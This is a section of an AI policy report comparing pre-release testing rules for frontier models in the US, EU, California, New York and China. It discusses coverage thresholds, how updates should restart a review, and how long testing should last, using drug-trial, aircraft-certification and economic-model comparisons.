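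Separate agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, predate the order. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The institute could test the models and tell the companies what it found. The agreements set no minimum testing period and gave the institute no power to delay a release or withdraw a model.

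Under the agreements, the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024. The two institutes published their results four weeks later, on November 19. Anthropic had the findings while they could still affect the release, but the public didn't see them until the model was already in use. A comment period before release would require publishing a summary of the results earlier.

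The June order gives CAISI no named role. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes part only through the Commerce Secretary, whom the other agencies must consult. BGR notes that the May draft lacked even this consultation requirement. The NSA's expertise and classified benchmark make it a sensible choice for testing cyberattack risks. But the agency is not used to explaining its work in public, so choosing it makes any later comment period harder to run.

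Britain's testing of models before release is also voluntary. Levi and colleagues think the government's role is more institutionalized there than in the American framework, because a standing institute does the testing.

The newest federal measure is the accord that six companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the signers agree to internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who stays with a company could notice things that a 30-day review would miss. However, the published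 milestones cover a company's general controls, and none requires the company to wait for the auditor before releasing a particular model.

### The European Union's duties and its power of recall

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Under Article 53, every developer of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open-weight models. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Unlike the United States, the EU does not exempt open-weight models in this class.

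Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the legal threshold for systemic risk, or of knowing that it will. The notice can come before training is complete, so the Commission may know about a model months before the public does. But the Act sets no waiting period after the notice, and the developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

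A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details of the Act. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. For each model with systemic risk, a company that signed writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time it puts the model on the market.

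A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report late, up to 15 business days (three weeks) after release, if it first provides a shorter interim report. The Code thus requires the company to do its analysis before release, but it doesn't give the regulator time to read the analysis and object. A government that wanted a real testing period could require the same report, say, 60 days earlier.

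The Commission's main powers apply after a model's release. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce these duties. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through the developer's interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

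Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets no timetable for emergencies. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can accept a binding promise to reduce the risk instead. These steps protect companies from hasty decisions and will often fix the problem better than a ban would. They could also take weeks, during which a dangerous hosted model might remain available unless its developer chose to suspend it.

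The public has no right to comment on a particular model. However, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. Nearly 1,000 participants also helped draft the Code. As in the FRONTIER Act, outsiders could help shape the standards but not the decision on a single model.

The power of recall was only four months old in December 2026. European data protection law provides a better-tested power, although the main example concerned privacy rather than dangerous capabilities. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered limits on ChatGPT over how OpenAI handled personal data. OpenAI blocked access in Italy for about four weeks and restored it on April 28, after making changes that included clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to the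 use of their data.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. The law allows them to publish the report on the same day as the model and doesn't require any state official to read it before the release.

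*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's approach. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check the companies' claims. The law is partly meant to gather information for later laws.

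SB 53 also penalizes large developers that break their own published voluntary frameworks, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic had still been bound by its pledge to pause, California could have fined it for ignoring the pledge, but not for removing it and explaining why. A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the bad publicity would probably do it more harm.

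Once a model is released, California's SB 53 requires its developer to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report the incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, which is the closest the law comes to public comment. Their reports could help trigger a rollback rule, but SB 53 gives the office no power to order a model off the market.

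New York's legislature came closer to forbidding releases. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The developer would have assessed the risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged that assessment in court. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing, and the amended law replaces the prohibition with disclosure duties much like California's, but keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no release has had to comply with it yet.

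Illinois's SB 315 follows California's approach, according to Singer and colleagues. Disclosure duties like these do not by themselves let a state block a model.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws, but not yet by statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some of those laws as overridden by federal rules. The Commission asked for public comments on its proposal in July 2026, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency had no such authority. That same summer, the White House settled its own framework for testing AI models without asking for public comment.

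### China's assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to research or purely internal use. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. Providers generally complete the filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they open a service to everyone, so it works much like a license.

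A technical standard from February 2024 required providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and test their service on at least 1,000 of them, with at least 90 percent of the answers acceptable. Providers also needed a separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95 percent. The model could refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set of harmless questions, a limit that matters because a model that refused everything would pass the other tests.

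A developer can run tests like these quickly and know whether it has passed. But many of the questions concern illegal content and political subjects, and the standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". Counting unacceptable answers is much easier than establishing that a model can't help someone attack a power grid. China's experience therefore shows that a government can require many models to pass tests before release, but it is weaker evidence of whether such tests would catch the dangers that worry American and European regulators.

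It is hard to establish how long providers wait. The rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but the Interim Measures set no limit for the assessment and filing as a whole. In one early case, Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on March 16, 2023 and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on August 31. The government was still writing the rules for most of that time, so the 168 days reflect the wait for a new system to start rather than the usual length of a review.

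The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Its public lists include only the services that succeeded and omit the dates their providers applied.

There is no public comment on individual services, but the public could comment on the draft Interim Measures in the spring of 2023. The final text was noticeably less strict. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective steps to improve the data. Once a service is running, the provider must stop illegal output when it finds it, correct the model and report the matter. Under Article 21, regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious.

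## Choosing which models and updates are covered

A release rule has to define which models are covered, meaning they must go through testing and public comment before release. The definition has to be broad enough to include dangerous models without filling the queue with harmless ones. Most laws and proposals define covered models by the computing power used in training, the size of the developer, or what the model can do.

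### Compute, company size and capability

Training compute is the number of basic calculations, called floating-point operations, used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

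Training compute is a useful criterion because a developer can estimate it before training starts, which gives reviewers months to prepare. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable measure for now. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that the model is not among the most capable, but it must supply evidence and cannot cite its safeguards as the reason. A release rule should also exclude arguments based on safeguards, because the review is partly meant to test them.

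A compute threshold wrongly covers models that took a lot of training but are narrow or mediocre. The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10^23, to help identify general-purpose models, and has to make an exception for models above it that can only transcribe speech. Thresholds also cover more models as training gets cheaper. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising that threshold. A long testing period for models above 10^25 would delay many that are well behind the frontier.

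Compute thresholds miss small but dangerous models. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, noted in its 2024 *Recommendations* that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. Better training methods make the problem worse. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years, a tenth of the threshold.

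NTIA also points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth of the parameters. This is better evidence against counting parameters than against counting compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more data, so the two took roughly similar amounts of computing.

Company size indicates which developers can afford a review. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that federal obligations should apply to developers that both train models using more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The compute condition excludes a large company's minor translation model, which a revenue test alone would wrongly cover. But a startup with $300 million in revenue and $800 million in research spending could train a frontier model without being covered.

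A model that breaks into a hospital's systems does as much harm if it came from a small company as from a large one. Sparing small companies months of delay is a reasonable aim, but company size is a better basis for setting fees, or for deciding who gets government help with testing, than for exempting a model from the tests.

A capability threshold most closely matches the rule's purpose. Examples include OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity and the classified benchmark in the June executive order. The EU's legal definition is relative. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. A relative standard works badly for a release rule, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model appears. A fixed level for each danger would avoid this problem.

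Capability thresholds also misclassify some models. They wrongly cover a model that does well on practice exercises but fails against real, defended systems, and they leave out one whose abilities the testers failed to draw out. They are also circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules require testing it.

Regulators can avoid the circularity by using compute as a first filter. NTIA recommends using numerical measures to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Every model trained with more than 10^25 operations could go through a screening of, say, two weeks, and only those that reach a set level in cyberattack, biological or autonomous capabilities would enter the full testing and comment periods. The regulator would also need the power to include a smaller model. The European Commission already has a version of this power, and can designate a model below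 the compute threshold as posing systemic risk.

### Which changes should restart the clock

A hosted model can change substantially after release without getting a new name. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sorts the changes that can alter an AI system's risks into those that affect the model, the system around it, its safeguards and the people who oversee it. Companies including Apple and Microsoft provided support or input for the paper. A release rule could treat the most common changes as follows.

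| Change | Restart the testing period? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot (a fixed, stored version) | Only if it differs materially from the last reviewed version | A new label or date reveals nothing about what the model can do |
| Further training | Yes, if dangerous capabilities rise or refusals weaken | Training changes the model itself, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend |
| New tools | Yes, for the risks the tools affect | A model that could only describe an attack may now be able to carry it out |
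| Longer working time per task | Yes, above the limit that reviewers tested | The model can make more attempts and finish tasks it used to abandon |
| Weaker safeguards | Yes, for the risks they covered | The original approval relied on them |
| Stronger safeguards | No, but the developer must notify the regulator | A delay would leave a known weakness open |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Usually not, unless it unlocks tools or relaxes refusals | Developers edit these often, mostly to adjust tone or format |

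The underlying test is whether the change could have altered the result of the review. Anthropic's proposal applies a similar test to system cards, requiring a new one when a model is materially more capable than any the developer has deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability.

When a testing period restarts, reviewers may need to repeat only some of the tests. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, which Schnurr describes, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product does not have to redo tests on aspects the modification does not affect. Similarly, if a developer gave its chatbot a web browser, reviewers would test it again for cyberattacks and fraud but could keep most of their earlier findings on biology.

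### What the EU and the FDA do about updates

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the law's safety requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. This rule is still untested because the high-risk duties apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

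The Commission's guidelines take almost the opposite approach to general-purpose models. A model counts as the same model however much further training the original developer does after the main training run. Only someone other than the original developer can create a new model by modifying it, normally by using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The EU can use this definition because developers of the most capable models must assess their risks continuously. In a rule with a fixed testing period, the definition would create a serious loophole, because a developer could get a weak version through the review and then train it into a much stronger one.

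The one-third test would not work well for a release rule either. The Commission expects few modifications to reach it currently. An outsider can strip a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars, far less than a third of what a frontier model costs to train.

The FDA has more experience with updates. It clears many medical devices by comparing them with existing ones, and the manufacturer of such a device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

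For example, a company with software that spots fractures on X-rays could get advance permission to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as the software still finds a stated share of fractures. That permission would not cover using the software to detect tumors.

The FDA and the EU both exempt changes that the manufacturer foresaw, so manufacturers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. Schnurr notes that EU providers can choose strategically how widely to define the original assessment. The FDA guards against this better because its own staff must accept the plan, while the EU lets providers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves.

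For AI models, a plan should set limits on test results rather than list intended changes. *Certified Safe*, the proposal for licensing AI models, warns that new abilities can appear in unpredictable jumps, so a developer may not know what a round of training will add. A plan could allow monthly retraining as long as scores on cyberattack and biology tests stay below agreed ceilings and the model still refuses at least a set share of harmful requests. If a version exceeded a ceiling, the developer would have to hold it back for review.

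Even a change that stays within its plan can disrupt other systems that rely on the model. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. An approved update makes the first program more accurate, but the unchanged alarm program now receives scores it was not designed for and may perform worse. Businesses that build on an AI model face the same problem, so the plan should also require the developer to give them notice and keep the old version available for a while.

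### A large upgrade split into five

Suppose a rule restarts the testing period when a model gains 10 points or more on a set of 100 cyberattack tasks. The last version that reviewers examined solved 40. The developer has an upgrade that would raise this to 70, and to avoid a review it releases the upgrade in five parts, each adding 6 points.

| Update | Tasks solved | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last reviewed version | Review under a cumulative test? |
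|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 2 | 52 | 6 | 12 | Yes |
| 3 | 58 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 4 | 64 | 6 | 12 | Yes |
| 5 | 70 | 6 | 6 | No |

If the rule compares each update with the one before, no single update gains 10 points, and the model gains 30 without any review. A cumulative test compares each update with the last reviewed version. The second update is then 12 points ahead and goes to review. Once it passes, its score of 52 becomes the new baseline, and the fourth update triggers another review. The developer would do better to submit the full upgrade at once, because splitting it leads to two reviews instead of one.

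Under the cumulative test, the public version can never be 10 or more measured points ahead of what reviewers have seen. Similarly, under the FDA's guidance on device changes, manufacturers should compare a modified device with the most recently cleared version. Anthropic's wording for system cards is weaker because it compares a new model with those the developer has already deployed, so every small release could raise the baseline for the next one.

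The test set has to be large enough to measure the gain reliably. With 100 tasks, treated as independent trials, a true gain of 6 points would by chance appear as a gain of 10 points or more in over a quarter of tests. With 1,000 tasks, that would happen in only about 4 percent of tests. The rule should also count gains separately for each danger, so that averaging doesn't hide a rise in biological capability. It should apply the same comparison to tools and working time, because a web browser, permission to run code and a ten-hour time limit might each look minor as a separate update but together make a very different product.

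Regulators can make the comparison only if they know which versions exist. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would register models before deployment and record the compute used in training, retraining and later adjustments. Developers would check their entries twice a year, which is too slow for models that change every few weeks. A release rule would therefore need an entry for each update.

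### Use before public release

A rule tied to public release does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own work. Such a model may be the most capable in existence, and may have access to the company's code and fewer safeguards than the public version. A longer testing period makes this gap more important, because the developer can keep using the model privately while everyone else waits.

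Existing rules cover internal use only in part. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It is unclear whether using a model to help train its successor would count. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal models substantially riskier than the public ones, but a developer could use such a model for months before the report came out.

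A rule could instead start at first internal use, when employees or automated agents first use the model for anything other than testing it. Before then, the developer would notify the regulator, report the results of a short set of tests and show that it had secured the model against theft. It would also limit which systems the model can reach and keep logs that inspectors can read. A full testing period at this stage would be excessive, since developers try out many versions they never release. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones suggests that developers could tolerate a review of about two weeks.

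Even this rule would have taken effect too late for the Hugging Face breach, which began during an evaluation. Containment requirements therefore have to apply to the tests themselves. The rule is also harder to enforce than one for public releases, which anyone can see. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment first among the main challenges for its scheme, and recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

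Some practices also fall between internal use and release. Schnurr describes developers putting unreleased models on public comparison sites such as LMArena, sending some users of an existing product to a new version, and offering private previews to selected customers. EU law exempts testing before a model goes on the market but not testing "in real-world conditions", and it is unclear whether the exemption covers these practices. A release rule could exempt tests with a capped number of informed participants and treat anything larger as a release. Without a cap, a developer could give a million people access and still claim the exemption.

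### Whether open-weight models need stricter rules

The main argument for testing open-weight models more strictly is that copies cannot be recalled, so a mistake in the review is permanent. The tests also have to be different, because reviewers of a hosted model can count its filters and account checks as protection, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. Reviewers should therefore test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and after fine-tuning it for the dangerous task being assessed.

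NTIA nevertheless concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, but it left open the possibility of doing so later. It argued that a ban would prevent researchers and regulators from learning about the models, and that restrictions would heavily burden the developers and users of open models. On this view, the relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with hosted models, other downloads or a search engine. Some dangers may also be easier to control elsewhere, for instance by restricting the materials needed to build a weapon.

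These arguments are stronger against a ban than against a test. NTIA itself recommended criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, with the results published where possible. The models of 2024 were also much weaker, so NTIA's finding on the evidence is of little use for judging today's models.

The strongest objection to prior testing is that developers abroad can publish similar weights at any time. If they do, holding back a domestic model protects nobody and loses its developer users. A rule could therefore give quick clearance to any model that is no more dangerous, after fine-tuning, than one people can already download. The rule would have to rule out even slight increases in danger. Otherwise, open-weight developers could together raise the danger in small steps, as the single developer did with its five small updates, and no cumulative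 test on any one company would catch it.

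## Setting the length of the testing period

Whether a covered model should spend two weeks or three years in testing depends on what the extra time would reveal. Three years would be too long if testers found every important flaw in the first month, but it might be justified if the worst flaws take that long to appear.

### Flaws that take days, months or years to find

Automated tests find some flaws within days. A developer can ask a model thousands of questions about pathogens, or give it a set of practice hacking tasks, and repeat the tests after each change to the model. Once these tests are finished, extending the testing period adds nothing unless someone writes new ones.

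Other flaws take skilled people weeks or months to find. An attacker has to learn how the model reacts, combine tricks that only partly work, and build software that draws out more of the model's abilities. The GPT-4 tester who recalled that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months was describing this kind of work. Extra staff can shorten the time needed. Ten teams working for a month would probably find much of what one team finds in ten months, but not all of it, because some discoveries build on earlier ones.

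Some harms appear only after people have used a model for years. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites experimental evidence that people who rely on language models may choose whatever saves effort now and neglect the effects on their memory and independence. A one-month test can't show how this affects a student over several years of school.

Wide use can also expose rare failures quickly. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its launch, partly because so many people were trying. To find rare failures, a regulator can therefore add more users or automated trials instead of months of testing. This doesn't work for harms that develop slowly, because a week of use, even by a million students, reveals little about how a chatbot affects a student over three years.

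| Kind of flaw | What finds it | Time needed | Would more testers shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dangerous capability | Existing tests | Days | There is little left to shorten |
| Jailbreak or hidden capability | Skilled attackers | Weeks or months | Partly |
| Rare failure in ordinary use | A very large number of realistic trials | Days or weeks, if the trials are realistic enough | Yes |
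| Slow harm to users or institutions | Watching people who use the model | Years | Hardly |

A closed test can't find harms that develop slowly, however long it lasts, because only the developer and its testers use the model. The possibility of such harms is therefore not a good reason to run a closed test for several years.

### What takes the years in drug trials and aircraft certification

A new drug takes an average of 10.5 years to get from the start of human trials to approval, according to BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. The FDA's *Step 3* describes three phases of trials, each usually larger than the one before. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the average length of each phase between 2011 and 2020.

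| Stage | Participants | Length given by the FDA | Average, 2011–2020 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 2.3 years | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years | Collect more safety data and design the final trials |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 3.3 years | Show a benefit and detect rarer side effects |
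| Regulatory process | None | Not given | 1.3 years | Decide on approval |

The averages for the first two phases are longer than the FDA's ranges, probably because they include planning and the gaps between trials. After approval, companies may run phase 4 studies with several thousand more patients.

The regulatory process takes about an eighth of the 10.5 years, so speeding it up would not shorten the total much. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* compares rare-disease drugs that went through certain FDA programs for speeding up development with those that did not. The median time in trials was 7.2 years with the programs and 8.2 years without.

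Most of the time in drug trials is spent finding suitable patients, treating them, and waiting for the results. The phases also depend on one another, since researchers need the results of phase 1 to choose the doses for phase 2. The later trials have to be large because small ones miss uncommon side effects. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a trial of 100 people and a 95 percent chance in a trial of 3,000.

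Developers can compress this schedule in an emergency. Covid-19 vaccines took an average of seven months from the start of trials to emergency authorization, compared with more than nine years for vaccines approved in the previous five years. The Covid-19 developers overlapped the phases and recruited tens of thousands of volunteers, and infections were common enough to produce results quickly. Emergency authorization also requires less evidence than full approval.

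AI testing has no real equivalent of a drug trial's wait for patients. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 relevant conversations, testers who run 300,000 simulated conversations have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one such answer. They could do this in days, although simulated users may not behave like real ones and someone still has to recognize the dangerous answer. The closest parallel to a drug's slow side effects is harm that develops slowly in users, and testers need real users to find it.

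AI developers could borrow the order of drug trial phases more easily than their length. The FDA lets a few dozen people take a drug before it lets thousands take it, and each group's results affect what the next group receives. Before the first group starts, the FDA has 30 days to review the plan and can order the company to delay the trial. The voluntary 30-day federal window for AI models comes at a similar point but doesn't let the government order a delay.

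Certifying a new type of airliner usually takes about five to nine years, but much of that overlaps with designing and building the aircraft. US rules require at least 300 hours of reliability flying for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine, which is less than two weeks of continuous flight. AI development has little equivalent to making parts and testing them until they break. A long process can also miss serious problems. The Boeing 737 Max spent about five years in certification, but regulators missed the danger in flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

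One aviation rule would transfer well to AI models. Engineers test an airframe for metal fatigue by loading it repeatedly to simulate years of flights, and the regulator can approve the aircraft before they finish. Until the test is complete, no aircraft of that type may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated. This limit rises as the test simulates more flights, so airlines can use new aircraft while the slowest test continues.

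### A simple model of the best length

A small calculation can show which facts matter most to the length of a test. The numbers in it are invented for illustration. Let B be the benefit that the public loses for each month of delay, p the chance that the model has a severe flaw, and L the cost of that flaw if the model is released with it. Let r be the share of that cost that reversing the release would avoid, and k the monthly rate at which testing finds flaws. After t months of testing, the total expected cost is:

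Cost = B·t + pL(1 − r)e^(−kt)

The first term is the cost of waiting, which rises steadily. The second is the expected damage from a flaw that testers haven't found yet, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Testing should continue until another month would save no more than it costs. That gives the best length:

t* = (1/k) ln(pL(1 − r)k/B)

If the fraction inside the logarithm is below 1, the best length is zero, because even the first month of testing does more harm than good. In the table, B is 1, so all losses are in months of lost benefit, and p is 0.05, a one-in-20 chance of a severe flaw.

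| Case | L | k | r | Best length | Expected cost at that length | Expected cost with no testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate loss, fast testing | 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.2 months | 5 | 10 |
| Large loss, slow testing | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 32 months | 52 | 100 |
| The same, with partial reversal | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 18 months | 38 | 50 |
| Large loss, fast testing | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.8 months | 10 | 100 |
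| Moderate loss, slow testing | 200 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first case, testing initially reduces expected damage by 5 units a month and costs 1 unit a month. After 3.2 months the reduction has fallen to 1 unit a month, which equals the cost, so testing should stop. If the potential loss is ten times larger but testing is just as fast, the test lasts only 7.8 months. It lasts 32 months only when the loss is large and testing is also slow. In that case k is 0.05, and testers need about 14 months for an even chance of finding the flaw.

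Slow testing doesn't always justify a longer period. In the last case, the potential loss is moderate and testers find flaws too slowly for waiting to be worthwhile. Whatever the value of k, the best length is also never more than pL(1 − r)/B divided by about 2.7. A three-year test can therefore be best in this model only if the expected loss that reversal can't avoid equals at least 98 months of the benefit from release.

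A reversal clause shortens the best testing period because it makes mistakes less harmful. If reversal could avoid half the loss, the second case would need 18 months of testing instead of 32. The share of the loss that reversal could avoid, r, is close to zero for an open-weight model. For a hosted model, r is higher for a fraud campaign that needs continued access than for instructions that someone has already copied.

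The model assumes that testers find flaws at a constant rate, but they usually find the easy ones first, so the later months may achieve less than the formula implies. It also treats finding a flaw as the same as fixing it. It leaves out rivals, harm during testing, and the option of giving only a few people access. Finally, it treats a 5 percent chance of losing 2,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 100, but a government that particularly feared a catastrophe would want to test for longer.

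Nobody knows the true values of p and L either, and errors in them matter more when testing is slow. If L were 20,000 instead of 2,000, the best testing period would grow by less than 5 months with fast testing, but from 32 months to 78 with slow testing. A legislature therefore shouldn't take a number of months from this formula. It could reasonably ask advocates of a multi-year test for evidence that the possible loss is very large and that testing would keep producing useful findings after the first year.

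### Limited release as a way to learn

In the simple model, a release is all or nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues study what happens when a regulator can first release an AI model to a limited number of people. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its results are mathematical proofs rather than measurements of real releases.

The model has two periods, representing the short run and the long run. In the first, a developer releases its AI system to some number of users. Each user benefits, but the system may harm them or the rest of the population, and the harm to others grows with the number of users. Early use may produce information about these harms. More users make this more likely, though each additional user raises the probability by less than the one before. In the second period, the regulator uses any new information to decide whether to allow a wider release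 or withdraw the system.

Developers in this model release too much because they bear only a small part of the harm to others and expect less harm than society does. The best policy is to allow full release at once if uncertainty is low, and otherwise to require a limited release, after which the regulator approves or withdraws the system.

The paper also gives a formula for the best number of users in the limited release, which rises with the value of the information and falls with the expected harm from each early user. Suppose the population is 100 million, a trial with a million users would certainly settle the question, and a trial with a quarter as many would have an even chance of settling it. With one plausible ratio of benefit to harm, the formula gives 250,000 users. If the expected net harm from each user were twice as high, it would give 62,500 users, and the chance of learning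 the answer would fall to 25 percent.

Taxes on harm are generally not enough here, although economists often prefer them to restrictions. A developer that expects to cause little harm also expects to pay little tax later, so the tax won't make it cautious enough. An upfront tax could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is. Developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because that would lower the tax. A limit on users followed by an approval decision works whatever the developer believes.

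The argument depends on treating society's beliefs as the right standard. If regulators are too fearful and developers are closer to the truth, the same policy will restrict useful models for no good reason. The paper acknowledges other difficulties, including the risk that large companies will shape the rules in their own interest.

The results change when the first release can't be reversed. Early access then has no value as an experiment, because the regulator can't act on what it learns. The best policy is to either approve or forbid the release. This applies to a developer that publishes a model's weights on the first day, and it is another reason to start with a hosted version.

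Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, as an example of a company restricting a release to learn about risks to society. They recall that many people found this behavior implausible when they first presented their paper. The example supports them only in part, because Anthropic was also giving defenders time to repair their software. The two periods in their model have no fixed length, so the model can help a regulator choose how many people should have early access but not how many months that access should last.

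### Why irreversible damage favors waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) looks at the spread of a new technology through a whole economy, which takes much longer. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, which do more damage the more capable it is. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example, since removing chatbots from them may be impossible even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

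A sector should switch to a new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful one. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the value of what it would lose. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster seem less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

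In the paper's numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

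A better technology can spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage it can do grows with its abilities, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. In the paper's equations for this example, the first sectors still adopt the faster technology earlier, after about 9 years compared with 18 for the slower one, but its most dangerous uses have to wait longer. The result also depends on the damages being large. For uses whose harm would be smaller than their output, faster growth leads to faster adoption.

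These decades are estimates of when whole industries should adopt a technology, not of how long to test an AI model. The authors call their work a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. With the numbers in their example, three years without a disaster would reduce the estimated risk only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. At that rate, regulators would learn very little from a multi-year rule that consisted mostly of waiting.

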